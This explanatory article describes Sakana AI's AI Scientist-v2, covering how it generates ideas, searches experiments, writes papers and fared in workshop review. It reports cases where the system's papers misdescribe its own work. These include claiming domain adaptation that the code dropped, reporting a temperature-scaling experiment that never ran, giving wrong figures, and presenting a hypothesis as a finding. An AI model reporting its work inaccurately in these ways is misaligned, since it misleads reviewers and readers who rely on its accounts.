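# The AI Scientist-v2: how it searches for experiments, writes papers and falls short

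## What is The AI Scientist-v2, and how does it differ from the first version?

The AI Scientist-v2 is a system that carries out small machine-learning research projects and writes them up as scientific papers. Given a text file describing a broad topic, it generates research ideas, writes and runs code to test one of them, plots the results and produces a finished paper as a PDF, with references. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released the system in April 2025 together with researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the University of Oxford. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) reported in a preprint that each paper took between several hours and 15 hours, the limit they had set. The system drew attention because one of its papers scored well enough with human reviewers to earn a place at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations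 (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues published a fuller account, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, in the journal Nature in 2026. They treat the system and its 2024 predecessor as two modes of a single AI Scientist, calling version 1 "template-based" and version 2 "template-free".

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given written instructions, called a prompt, it can answer questions or write code. An agent is a language model run in a loop. Software carries out the action the model specifies, such as running a script or searching a database, and returns the result to the model, which then generates the next action. A vision-language model, or VLM, takes images as well as text, and version 2 uses one to critique its own figures. The developers used existing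 models, mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI, instead of training new ones, and wrote the prompts and the program that connects them. They limited the system to machine learning research because experiments in that field can usually be run entirely on a computer.

### Who built it

Yutaro Yamada, Robert Tjarko Lange and Cong Lu share first authorship of the preprint. Yamada is a research scientist at Sakana AI with a doctorate in statistics and data science from Yale, according to the biography for Yamada's ICLR talk, *The AI Scientist-v2*. According to the preprint's list of contributions, Yamada co-led the project and coded its core, which consists of the tree search that chooses which experiments to try and the version that works without templates. Yamada also ran paper-generation experiments and checked many of the resulting papers and their code.

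Lange coded core parts of the VLM reviewer and organised communication with the workshop. Cong Lu worked on idea generation and the paper-writing framework, and led the application for ethics approval. Jeff Clune and David Ha supervised. Chris Lu, who had led development of version 1, advised on version 2. Members of this small team both built the system and wrote the detailed assessments of the papers it generated, which matters when weighing those assessments.

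### Version 1 and its code templates

Version 1 could not start from a topic alone, because a person first had to write a code template for each area of research. The template was a small working experiment that the system would then modify. One template, which Yamada and colleagues reprint in the supplement to the Nature paper, is a script of a few hundred lines that trains a diffusion model, a kind of generative model that learns to turn random noise into data. The data are points in a plane, arranged as a circle, a line, a pair of moons or a dinosaur. The script loads the points, trains the model for 10,000 steps, generates new points and measures how closely they match the real ones. Another template trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. Templates also came with a folder of style files and section headings for the paper, as Sakana AI explained when it launched version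 1.

All the later steps stayed close to this code. The prompt for generating ideas contained the full script, a request for something the model could "feasibly investigate with the code provided", and a warning that no other datasets or resources would be available. The model scored each idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty, and added it to an archive that later ideas could build on. It then had up to ten rounds of queries to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, to check whether somebody had already done the same thing.

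For the experiments, version 1 gave the idea to Aider, an open-source coding assistant that edits existing programs. The model listed at most five experiments. Aider changed the script for the first one, and the system ran it, then moved on to the next. If a run crashed, Aider received the error message and could try again, up to four times per experiment. Notes on each result went into a plain-text journal, which Aider later used to fill in the paper section by section.

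This design limited version 1 to topics for which people had written a template. It also kept the ideas narrow. Three of version 1's papers appear in full in the Nature supplement, and each is a variation on a standard small experiment. Going by their titles, they concern diffusion models for low-dimensional data, writing style in character-level language models, and the effect of initial weights on "grokking" (a network's sudden late improvement on data outside its training set).

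Version 1's experiments were limited in depth because each change to the code built directly on the experiment just before it. A poor second experiment therefore became the basis for the third. The system could not compare several alternatives and continue from the best. Yamada and colleagues report in the preprint that version 1's research was often "short-sighted", and give this as a reason for replacing the single line of experiments with a branching search.

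The main differences between the versions are these:

| | Version 1 (2024) | Version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What a person supplies | A working experiment in code for each topic | A written description of the topic |
| Form of an idea | A change to the template | A short research proposal |
| Literature search | After the model has stated the idea | During drafting |
| Source of the code | Aider edits the template | A language model writes the script from scratch |
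| Order of experiments | Up to five, one after another | A branching search, several at a time |
| Data | The datasets in the template | Mostly public datasets from Hugging Face |
| VLM checks on figures | No | Yes |
| Outside peer review | None | Three papers sent to one workshop |

In the README, the introductory page of the code repository, the developers wrote that version 2 does not necessarily produce better papers than version 1, particularly where a strong template exists. They credited version 1 with high success rates because it follows a well-defined template, and described version 2 as broader, more exploratory and more likely to fail. They recommended version 1 for tasks with a clear objective and a solid foundation, and version 2 for open-ended exploration. The blogger lovkush quoted this passage in *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?* in the week of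 the release, and pointed out that neither the announcement nor the preprint contained it. The quoted passage has no figures for either success rate, so the size of the gap is unclear. A lower success rate for version 2 makes sense, though, because a template guarantees at least one working experiment before the system starts, while version 2 has to produce its first one itself.

### What replaces the template

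In version 2, an idea begins as a written proposal. The system prompts the model to act as an experienced researcher and write something like an exciting grant proposal, built on a simple question or hypothesis and within an academic laboratory's resources. The prompt includes the topic description, a list of the proposals generated so far, and an instruction to write something different. The finished proposal has fixed fields for a name, a title, a short hypothesis, related work, an abstract, planned experiments, and risks and limitations.

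At each step of drafting, the model can either search Semantic Scholar or declare the idea final. Search results go back into the prompt, and over several rounds of reflection the model reconsiders the proposal's quality, novelty and feasibility. This improves on version 1, where a paper found in the search could disqualify an idea but not change it. codepointer, in *[AI-Scientist-v2] Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, a walk-through of the code, argues that no idea can become final without at least one search. The code quoted there does not quite support this, because it includes only an instruction that the model "should" search at least once, which the model can ignore.

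The proposal behind the workshop paper is an example. It hypothesised that an extra penalty during training would improve compositional generalisation, a network's ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The plan was to test this on two standard synthetic benchmarks, then on machine translation, then on converting questions into formal queries, and to compare the penalty with rival methods. The finished paper tested the penalty only on synthetic arithmetic expressions. A proposal in version 2 therefore sets a direction, but the later stages may deliver much less than it describes.

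The system passes the final idea to the experiments as a structured file. A language model writes the first script from scratch, with instructions to produce a simple working baseline before attempting anything sophisticated. An experiment manager then takes the project through four stages, from this first prototype to tests of which components matter, with a tree search in each stage.

Without a template, the system also has to find its own data. Its prompt includes an instruction to use the Hugging Face Hub, a large online library of datasets and models, whenever possible. Many datasets there load with one standard line of code and are already split into training and test sets. Yamada and colleagues concede in the preprint that this arrangement is "somewhat ad-hoc", because not every dataset on the Hub supports that line of code. The Nature paper describes manual steps too. People can update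 the prompt's list of ten example datasets, and for data outside Hugging Face, a person downloads the files, stores them locally and adds instructions for their use to the prompt. One of the three workshop papers, on detecting crop pests, used a dataset from outside the Hub. The system may also generate synthetic data, as it did for the arithmetic expressions.

According to the preprint's abstract, version 2 "eliminates the reliance on human-authored code templates". lovkush, who acknowledged having only skimmed the material, disputed this. The idea-generation prompt printed in the preprint still requires that a proposal "can be done starting from the provided codebase". In the repository, lovkush found an idea-generation script that passed code to the model and a folder with some Python files that looked like starting code. However, these files were generic. They loaded data and trained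 a network, with no particular research question built in. lovkush concluded that the claim is literally false but that human code plays a much smaller part than before.

This is probably half right, since version 2 has dropped the complete, topic-specific experiment but keeps some human-written code that is general enough to suit many topics. The walk-through by codepointer traces idea generation to a different script, whose file name ends in "temp_free", and the version 2 prompt in the Nature paper has no slot for code, whereas the version 1 prompt has one. The sentence about a "provided codebase" therefore looks like a leftover. However, the launch script still handles an optional path to a code file, which suggests that users can attach starting code. The prompt for the first experiment also contains ready-made fragments, such as the lines that select a graphics processor and the layout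 for saving results.

### The release

The developers published the full code of version 2 on GitHub and the material from the workshop experiment in a separate repository, so anyone can inspect both the system and the papers submitted for review.

According to *AI Scientist-v2*, by the software developer Hoang Yell, The AI Scientist-v2 needs a Linux computer with an NVIDIA graphics processor and cannot run on an ordinary processor alone. SourcePulse's *AI-Scientist-v2 by SakanaAI* adds tools for producing PDFs and access keys for the language models, which may come from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A key for Semantic Scholar is optional. The user writes the topic description, runs one command to generate a file of ideas, and runs a second command to turn an idea into a paper. The second command runs about a dozen steps in sequence, starting with the search through experiments and continuing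 with the final plots, the citations, the write-up and an automated review.

Hoang Yell puts the cost of version 2's experiments at $15 to $20 per run, plus a few dollars for generating ideas and about $5 for writing the paper. Sakana AI put the cost of version 1 at about $15 per paper. The version 2 figures are for runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, writes the experiment code, and they appear to cover only model fees, not hardware. They are also per attempt, and version 2 fails more often than version 1, so a paper worth keeping will cost more than a single run.

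The system runs code written by a language model, and nobody reads that code first. The code may start other processes, go online or install software, so the README advises users to run everything inside a Docker container, which separates a program from the rest of the computer. In the Nature paper, Yamada and colleagues describe the generated code as confined to reading and writing files in its own working folder. That is hard to reconcile with the system routinely downloading datasets from the internet, so it is safer to follow the README.

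Sources disagree about the licence. Yamada and colleagues state in the Nature paper that both versions carry the Apache License 2.0, a permissive licence that lets people use, change and sell the code with few conditions. SourceForge, which hosts a copy of version 2, lists the equally permissive MIT License. Hoang Yell reports a custom "AI Scientist Source Code License" that legally requires anyone who publishes the system's output to disclose that an AI wrote it. Neither Apache 2.0 nor MIT imposes such a duty. Hoang Yell's account is the most specific of the three, and it fits the developers' view, stated in the preprint, that all AI-generated papers should carry a clear label. Still, it is second-hand, and developers can change a licence between releases. The licence file in the downloaded copy is the best guide for anyone planning to publish with the system.

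## How does it search through experiments, and does more search help?

Version 2 takes its search method from AIDE, an earlier program for machine-learning engineering (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025). AIDE treats writing machine-learning code as an optimisation problem. Every possible script s has a score h(s), such as its accuracy on data held back from training, and AIDE looks for the script with the highest score. The score depends only on the script, so AIDE can compare any two scripts directly, however it arrived at them.

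AIDE stores its scripts in a tree, where each script branches into attempts to repair or improve it. It follows a fixed rule to choose the next step. It first writes a set number of independent drafts. After that, if a script has crashed and still has repair attempts left, AIDE tries to fix it. Otherwise, it improves the highest-scoring script that works. Each improvement changes only one thing, such as the optimiser, so that any difference in score can be traced to that change.

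The method did well on MLE-Bench, OpenAI's set of past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. Using GPT-4o, AIDE won a medal in 8.7% of the competitions, compared with 4.4% for OpenHands and 0.8% for MLAB, two other agents using the same model. Switching AIDE to a stronger model, o1-preview, nearly doubled its rate to 16.9%, about the same proportional gain as switching from OpenHands to AIDE.

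A research project has no single h(s). Two scripts in the same project may use different datasets or train towards different objectives, in which case their numbers are not comparable. Yamada and colleagues therefore changed AIDE's method by dividing the search into stages with different tasks and having a language model judge which experiment is most promising. According to codepointer, the code that picks the best node includes a warning to the model not to rely too heavily on validation loss (the error on held-back data) for the same reason.

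### The four stages

The stopping rules below for the experiment manager's four stages come from the preprint. The node counts are the limits used for the workshop papers.

| Stage | Task | Ends when | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary investigation | Get a minimal prototype working | A basic prototype runs | 21 |
| 2. Hyperparameter tuning | Adjust settings such as the learning rate | Training curves settle and the code runs on at least two datasets | 12 |
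| 3. Research agenda | Test the main idea | The budget runs out | 12 |
| 4. Ablation studies | Remove or change components to see which ones matter | The budget runs out | 12 |

Stage 3 has one extra check. If experiments finish well within their time limit, the system suggests making them more complex.

At the end of each stage, a language model compares the tree's leaves (the nodes with nothing built on them yet) and picks one as the root of the next stage's tree. The system drops the other branches, so a poor choice at the end of stage 1 affects every later stage.

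The Nature paper has two rules for leaving stage 2. Its Methods section repeats the preprint's rule, but in the supplement Yamada and colleagues write that the code must outperform a baseline on metrics that a language model defines right after generating the idea. Read strictly, the supplement's rule would keep a failed idea from reaching stage 3, yet the workshop paper reported a failed idea.

An example run in the supplement also fits the Methods rule better. It tested a training penalty meant to stop an image classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as the colour of a handwritten digit. Stage 1 produced a small demonstration on coloured digits. In stage 2, the system tuned the settings and added a second dataset, of coloured clothing pictures. It measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of class and colour. On digits, the best version with the penalty reached 95.4%,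 against 94.4% without it. On clothing, it reached 31.1%, against 31.5%. Despite this mixed result, the system went on to stage 3, where it added a third dataset and a stronger network, and then produced ten ablations in stage 4.

The released code may explain the discrepancy. According to codepointer, the code at this point records whether the stage is complete, the reasoning for that decision and any missing criteria. This looks more like a language model's overall judgement than a fixed numerical threshold.

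### What happens in a node

An ordinary node goes through these steps:

1. A language model writes a short plan and a complete Python script.
2. The system runs the script for up to an hour. If the script crashes, the system saves the error message, marks the node as buggy and stops there.
3. A script that runs to the end saves its measurements, such as losses and accuracies, in data files.
4. The system generates a second script, which turns those files into plots, and a VLM examines the plots.
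5. If the VLM flags a problem, the node is buggy. Otherwise it is non-buggy, and the system can build on it.

The label "buggy" therefore covers both a program that crashed and a sound experiment whose plot lacks a legend.

When a node is buggy, its child is an attempt to repair it, written from a prompt that includes the faulty code, the error output and any feedback on the plots. To improve a non-buggy node, a language model first reads the node's code and results, names the biggest problem and proposes a fix, which the child node then tries. The prompt for identifying the problem includes the instruction "Never criticize the lack of statistical rigor", on the grounds that a later step will deal with it.

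The search also uses four specialized kinds of node. Hyperparameter nodes try new settings in stage 2, and ablation nodes remove or change a component in stage 4. For both, the system keeps a list of past attempts so that it doesn't repeat them. Replication nodes rerun an experiment with different seeds. Aggregation nodes combine the replications into plots with means and standard deviations, without running any experiments themselves.

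The later step that the prompt refers to is replication, in which the system by default reruns the best node of each stage with three seeds. codepointer argues that this will expose a result that came from a lucky seed. It should help, but the reruns happen after the system has picked the best node. They measure how much that node's result varies, but don't test whether a rejected node would have done better on average. The more nodes a stage has, the more likely its top result is partly due to luck.

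### How the system chooses what to try next

In each round the system picks several nodes and expands them in parallel, using up to four workers by default. It picks a buggy node with a set probability. Otherwise it uses best-first search: a language model compares the non-buggy nodes on their metrics, the course of their training and the quality of their plots, and the system expands the most promising one. The maximum debug depth limits how many repairs in a row the system attempts before it abandons a branch.

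For the workshop papers, the debug probability was 1.0 and the maximum depth was 3. A probability of 1.0 means the system always chose to repair a buggy node when one was eligible, as AIDE does. For the later comparison of language models in the Nature paper, Yamada and colleagues lowered the probability to 0.2 and raised the depth to 4. Hoang Yell's *AI Scientist-v2* lists the corresponding settings in the released configuration as debug_prob and max_debug_depth.

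As an invented example, suppose stage 3 tests whether blurred training photos help a classifier recognise blurry pictures. The root, taken from stage 2, has an accuracy of 70%. There are three workers, and the debug probability is 1.0.

| Round | Node | Built on | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Root | Crashes because image sizes do not match | Buggy |
| 1 | B | Root | 71% accuracy, clear plots | Non-buggy |
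| 1 | C | Root | 78% accuracy, plot has no legend | Buggy |
| 2 | A1 | A | Crashes with a new error | Buggy |
| 2 | B1 | B | 74% accuracy, clear plots | Non-buggy |
| 2 | C1 | C | 78% accuracy, legend added | Non-buggy |

After the first round, nodes A and C are buggy, so two workers repair them. With no buggy node left, the third worker improves B, which the language model chooses over the root. After the second round, C1 is the likely choice for further work. The system can try to repair A1 again, but it will abandon the branch if the repairs keep failing.

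If the debug probability were 0.2 and each worker drew separately, there would be a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) that none of the three workers attempted a repair in round two. The best result would then go unused until a later round because of a missing legend. A high probability has a drawback too, because one crash and three failed repairs take up four of a stage's 12 nodes.

### Running time and models

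The four limits add up to 57 nodes of up to an hour each. With four workers, that is 15 rounds, or 15 hours if every round takes the full hour. The limit for a whole paper is also 15 hours, but that includes replications and writing, so most experiments must take less than an hour. The Methods section of the Nature paper gives a slightly different range, from several hours to "over 15 hours".

The models changed between the two publications. For the workshop papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the experiment code, and GPT-4o gave feedback on results and plots. The Nature paper describes a stronger set-up, in which Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code and OpenAI's o3 generates ideas and criticises the code after each run. GPT-4o still examines the plots and guides the choice of nodes. The code model's output limit also rose from 8,192 to 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).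 The listed version of Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, a month after the preprint, so the set-up that the Nature paper mainly describes did not produce the workshop papers.

### When code that runs beats code that tests the idea

In a Kaggle competition, the script with the higher score is better by definition. But a research script can run without errors and still test the wrong thing, as happened in the workshop paper on detecting crop pests.

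The paper is framed partly as a study of domain adaptation, which means getting a model trained on one kind of data to work on another. Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found that the system had tried to implement this properly. One script was meant to train a single model on three datasets together, containing satellite photos, medical images and pictures of everyday objects. It was also meant to train a second classifier to tell which dataset an image came from, a common technique for pushing the main model towards features that the datasets share. These attempts failed to run, and the system went on with a simpler script that trained a separate model on each dataset and used no domain-adaptation technique. The paper still described the result as "multi-dataset training" and drew conclusions about domain adaptation.

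Yamada and colleagues think the system would probably have chosen the fuller script if it had run. This is plausible because the search rules prevent the system from selecting a crashed node as the best one, however well its code fits the hypothesis, and the system abandons the node after a few repairs. A working node that tests the hypothesis less well can still be selected. The system detects crashes automatically, but it relies on a language model to judge whether an experiment has drifted from the original question.

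The system has some protection against drift because its prompts for repairs and improvements include the research idea. Yamada and colleagues write in the supplement that passing the idea and the best node forward keeps the stages consistent, but this did not prevent drift here. One case does not show how often drift occurs, but it is a reason to compare the final script with the proposal before trusting a generated paper. Better code models should make drift rarer, since fewer ambitious scripts would crash.

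### Do more nodes and newer models help?

The Nature paper includes two experiments on this question, and Sakana AI presented both as new results. The scores in both came from the Automated Reviewer, the developers' own language-model system for judging papers.

The first experiment compared eleven language models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each data point is the average score of six papers for version 2, two on each of three ideas, and of three papers for version 1. Scores rose with the model's release date. Yamada and colleagues report an R² of 0.517, so release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores, and a p-value below 0.00001. Papers from the newest models came close to the borderline for workshop acceptance.

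The second experiment varied the amount of search, with Claude Sonnet 4 writing the code. The total budget for stages 3 and 4 was 4, 8, 16 or 32 nodes, split equally between them. To imitate a smaller budget, Yamada and colleagues considered only the first 2, 4 or 8 nodes of a saved stage 3 tree, picked the best one, and ran stage 4 from it with the same number of nodes. Average scores rose with the number of nodes. A lucky start cannot explain the difference, because the smaller stage 3 searches are the opening parts of the larger ones.

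The error bars on this second result are probably too small. Each budget produced six papers, and the Automated Reviewer scored each one five times. Yamada and colleagues calculated the standard error as if these were 30 independent samples, but five reviews of the same paper are not independent. If the five reviews of each paper always agreed, the correct error bars would be √5, or about 2.2, times as wide. Both experiments also used only three ideas and two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, so the results may not carry over to other topics.

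The design also cannot show that the tree itself helps. It does not compare tree search with running the same number of experiments one after another, as in version 1, or with running several short searches and choosing the best paper. The result supports only the conclusion that more experiments led to higher-scoring papers.

### How reliable is the Automated Reviewer?

The Automated Reviewer uses OpenAI's o4-mini to read the text of a paper and fill in a review form based on the guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. It does this five times, then uses o4-mini to combine the five reviews into a final score and a decision to accept or reject.

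Yamada and colleagues tested it on ICLR papers with known decisions. One set had 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which o4-mini may have seen in training, and another had papers from 2025, after o4-mini's training data ended. For a human comparison, they used a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees, and measured how well one committee's decisions predicted the other's.

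| | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 | Human committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 69% | 66% | 66% |
| Rejected papers it would accept (false positives) | 45% | 52% | 17% |
| Accepted papers it would reject (false negatives) | 17% | 17% | 52% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. The Automated Reviewer matches people on this measure, which is the basis for the claim that it performs as well as they do. But the two err in opposite directions. The human committees rejected about half of the papers that other committees accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the papers that people rejected. The comparison is also inexact because the two sets of papers came from different conferences, as Yamada and colleagues acknowledge.

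False positives matter most when good papers are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 generated papers deserve acceptance and the 2025 error rates apply. The Automated Reviewer would accept about 8 of the 10 good papers and 47 of the 90 others, so about 85% of its acceptances would be mistakes.

Its leniency depends heavily on the prompt. In a separate test, Yamada and colleagues added an instruction to reject when uncertain. The false positive rate fell from 45% to 18% and the false negative rate rose from 15% to 41%, while balanced accuracy barely changed. A single accept decision or a score near the borderline is therefore weak evidence that a paper is good.

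The upward trends are more robust, because they would hold even if the Automated Reviewer scored every paper too high by the same amount. But its ranking ability is modest. Given one accepted and one rejected paper from 2025, it scores the accepted one higher about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A bigger worry is that it reads only the finished paper, not the code or experiment logs, so it could not have detected that the pest-detection script had dropped the domain-adaptation method. Newer models and longer searches may produce better experiments, or just more polished papers with more results to report, and the Automated Reviewer could reward either. Human reviewers could help distinguish the two, but the developers sent them only three papers, all from the 2025 set-up.

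## How does it check its figures and write the paper?

Version 2 uses GPT-4o as a vision-language model (VLM) for the plot check that can mark a node as buggy. During writing, it also uses GPT-4o to examine each figure together with its caption and the passages that discuss it.

### Checking plots during the experiments

During the experiments, the system prompts the VLM to critique each node's plots as a scientist would. Typical faults are missing legends, unclear labels and misleading displays. Yamada and colleagues also mention nonsensical axes and poor samples from generative models, both of which can reveal a fault in the experiment itself. For example, an accuracy axis that runs past 100% suggests an error in the calculation.

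The check produces a verdict, which codepointer traces to a variable named is_buggy_plots, and a written summary. The system uses the summary both when it improves working nodes and when it repairs buggy ones.

The VLM's comments also interpret the results. The Nature supplement includes the VLM's output for an ablation that compared four ways of setting the strength of a training penalty. The VLM ranks the four methods and comments on overfitting by reading the plots instead of the saved numbers. Some of these comments seem to be filed under the wrong plot. A description of how the penalty changes during training is stored under a file name about efficiency, and a description of training times is stored under one about robustness. Judging by the file names, three of the five descriptions belong to other files in the same folder.

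### From results to final figures

After the search, GPT-4o summarizes the records of the baseline, the main research and the ablations. The summaries list plots and key numbers, with a short interpretation of each. These interpretations can be too favorable. In the supplement's example of a first-stage summary, an accuracy of 69.57% on the worst-performing group is described as a "significant improvement", although the list of key numbers includes no baseline. Two other nodes using the same method reached about 95%.

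A language model then writes one Python script that draws every figure for the paper. The model's prompt includes instructions to load the saved result files, avoid repeated plots, place at most three plots side by side and put plots of synthetic data in the appendix.

According to codepointer, this step guards against invented data because the model receives only the locations of the result files. The system also removes the headline metrics from the summaries first. This should stop the model from making up points on a curve, but the script could still load the wrong file or mislabel a line. The model may also not be fully separated from the data, since the prompt allows it to copy single numbers from the summaries.

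### Drafting and revising

The system searches Semantic Scholar for references in up to 20 rounds and writes a reason for citing each paper. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), then writes the paper in a single pass. It writes in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most machine-learning papers. The prompt given to o1 contains the original idea, the summaries, the plotting script, and the figures' file names and VLM descriptions. For the workshop papers, the prompt also included a limit of four pages and four main-text figures, and an instruction to report negative results truthfully.

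The system compiles the draft into a PDF and starts a series of revisions. In each round, the model receives:

- warnings from chktex, a program that checks LaTeX files for mistakes
- the paper's current length and the page limit
- a list of unused figures and of references to figures that do not exist
- the VLM's comments on each figure
- a list of figures that appear in both the main text and the appendix

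The model returns the full paper, either revised or unchanged. Another prompt instructs the model to use VLM comments to decide which figures to keep, combine, delete or move to the appendix.

The system cuts each figure out of the compiled PDF and sends it to the VLM with the paper's abstract, the caption and the passages that mention the figure by number. The VLM describes the image, then assesses the image, the caption and the passages separately. codepointer argues that working from the PDF catches errors that are invisible in the LaTeX source, because a file can compile cleanly and still show a figure unrelated to its caption. This review cannot detect repeated figures because it handles one figure at a time, so the system runs a separate check for them.

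In version 1, Aider filled in a LaTeX template one section at a time, with a comment before each paragraph outlining its content. Yamada and colleagues describe version 2's method as simpler. It lets the model organise the paper as a whole, but each revision regenerates the full file and can introduce new errors anywhere in it.

They do not compare the two methods directly. Version 1 could at least report numbers accurately. In the sample paper that Yamada and colleagues examined most closely, the main results matched the experiment logs exactly.

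### Testing the checks on the label-noise paper

One of the two rejected workshop papers is a good test of these checks because Yamada and colleagues annotated it in detail and inspected its code. The paper examines how mislabeled training images affect image classifiers, particularly their calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 90% confident about each of 100 images, it gets about 90 of them right.

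The paper measures calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). The code sorts predictions into 15 bins by confidence and calculates:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and N is the total number. If 100 predictions all fall in one bin with an average confidence of 0.9, and 70 are correct, the ECE is 0.2. In the team's tests, the generated function gave the same results as a standard library.

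The system trained classifiers on three standard image datasets with different shares of wrong labels. It either replaced labels with random other classes (symmetric noise) or shifted them to the next class (asymmetric noise). The team's review found that the noise type had a consistent effect on calibration across the datasets. Many of the paper's serious faults arose in the writing.

| What the paper contains | What the team found | Could the figure checks reveal it? |
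|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of about 85% without noise | The figure shows 75% | Yes |
| ECE of up to 0.35 | The figure shows 0.23 or 0.24 | Yes |
| A discussion of ECE values in the third figure | The figure shows only accuracy | Yes |
| Three figures in the appendix | All three repeat figures from the main text | Yes |
| A small benefit from temperature scaling | The system never ran this experiment | Only in part |
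| Training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) | The code ran 20 or 30 | No |
| Results on photos of house numbers | The paper has no figure for them | No |

The first three errors are the kind of mismatch between text and figure that the VLM is prompted to look for. Those passages also refer to the figures by number, so the system should have sent the VLM everything needed to catch them.

Yamada and colleagues suggest that the duplicate check missed one of the repeated figures because the vertical axes had different scales. For another, they say the check may have missed the repeat, or the writing model may not have acted on the warning. Their annotations don't show which happened. A better VLM could help if the check missed the repeat. If the model didn't act on the warning, the system would need a rule that blocks a paper until every flagged fault is fixed.

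Both published workshop reviews gave the paper 3 out of 10, a clear rejection. One reviewer called it unfinished, citing unreadable figures and question marks where references should have been. The other could not connect the paper's central claim to the results. Neither mentioned the repeated figures. The developers also gave it 3 out of 10 as a workshop paper, with the lowest mark for presentation.

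People had already chosen the label-noise paper from seven write-ups of the same idea. Yamada and colleagues write that a final screening filtered out cases of question marks in citations and figures repeated in the appendix. The label-noise paper has both faults, so either the human screening missed them too or the other six versions were worse.

### Why the paper reported an experiment that never ran

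Temperature scaling, a standard way to correct overconfidence, divides a network's raw outputs by a number T before converting them into probabilities. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence without changing which class it ranks first. The generated code includes a short implementation, but the system never used it. The paper still reported that temperature scaling slightly reduced expected calibration error (ECE), and concluded that existing remedies are insufficient.

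Yamada and colleagues think the cause was the writing model's input, which included the experiment code and the plans drawn up before that code. Both mentioned temperature scaling, and the model probably described the planned experiment as if it had been run. The researchers did not test this explanation, for instance by removing the plans and generating the paper again.

The material for a paper can contain more about planned work than about findings. In the Nature supplement's example of a second-stage summary, which comes from a later run, the plan is long and the analysis field is empty.

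The label-noise proposal and the finished paper also share much of their wording. The proposal's abstract says the researchers "will assess" existing remedies, and the paper's abstract has nearly the same sentence in the present tense. The paper also repeats the proposal's hypothesis, that label noise "leads to overconfident and miscalibrated predictions", word for word as a finding. One reviewer could not connect this claim to the results. The model did leave out the proposal's promise of experiments on real-world noisy data, so it adjusted some of the text to match what had happened.

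The prompts already contained several warnings against inventing results, so another would probably not help much. Giving the writing model only experiments with saved results, and matching every reported result to a file, seems more promising.

The VLM receives no code or result files during writing, so it cannot check whether an experiment ran, whether a plot uses the right data or whether the training settings in the text are correct. It could have detected that the third figure contained no temperature-scaling results, but a plot's absence from the paper does not prove that the experiment was never run. For example, the system had generated another kind of calibration plot but left it out of the paper.

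### Does the VLM improve the papers?

Yamada and colleagues write that VLM feedback "significantly" improves the visual quality and clarity of the manuscripts, but they give no measurements. Neither the preprint nor the Nature paper compares manuscripts generated with and without it, and no other published test appears to isolate its contribution to version 2. There are also no figures for how often the VLM flags a sound plot or misses a faulty one. A fair test would run the same ideas with the VLM switched off at one stage at a time, then count the errors in the finished manuscripts.

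In the closest experiment in the Nature paper, Yamada and colleagues tested whether the Automated Reviewer predicted conference decisions better when it could examine a paper's figures through a VLM as well as read the text. Balanced accuracy was 69% with the VLM and 72% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. This suggests that seeing the figures adds little when judging a finished paper, but the experiment did not test whether feedback on figures helps to produce a better one.

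Evidence from another system is more encouraging. *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities* (2025) describes a research agent in which a VLM judges each plot and sends faulty ones back for correction. The agent solved 70–80% of its test tasks on the first attempt with the VLM, and 40–50% with only code and text. This gain may not carry over to version 2, because its prompts are generic and focus on legends, labels and captions, while the other system's VLM judged plots against criteria specific to the scientific field.

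## How good were its papers, and what are its known limits?

The main test of version 2 by human reviewers took place at "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB), an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative and unexpected results in deep learning. Three of its 43 submissions came from version 2. One scored well enough for acceptance, and the other two were clear or near-clear rejections.

### The workshop test

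Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. The University of British Columbia's ethics board approved the experiment, and ICLR's leadership and the workshop organisers cooperated. The developers agreed in advance to withdraw any accepted paper, because researchers had not settled whether fully automated work belongs in the scientific record.

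Reviewers scored the successful paper 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 placed it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. It was withdrawn before the final stage, in which organisers weigh the reviews and decide which papers to accept. According to Yamada and colleagues, the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference. Version 2 succeeded with one of its three papers, which is below the workshop's rate, but three papers are too few to show that it did worse than people. If each paper had a 70% chance of acceptance, at most one of the three would be accepted about 22% of the time.

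The table combines the reviewers' scores, the production figures in the Nature paper, and the developers' ratings of each paper as a workshop submission.

| Paper | Ideas generated | Experiments | Write-ups | Published reviewer scores | Developers' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 (shared) | 8 | 24 | 6, 7, 6 | 5 |
| Label noise | 25 (shared) | 6 | 7 | 3, 3 | 3 |
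| Crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 | 3, 7, 4 | 3 |

The reviewers' scores are noisy. One reviewer gave the pest paper a 7, matching the successful paper's highest score. One of the successful paper's 6s came from a reviewer who chose a confidence level meaning they had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper. The developers were harsher than the reviewers. They rated the successful paper a borderline accept for a workshop and a borderline reject for a conference, and thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

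### What people chose

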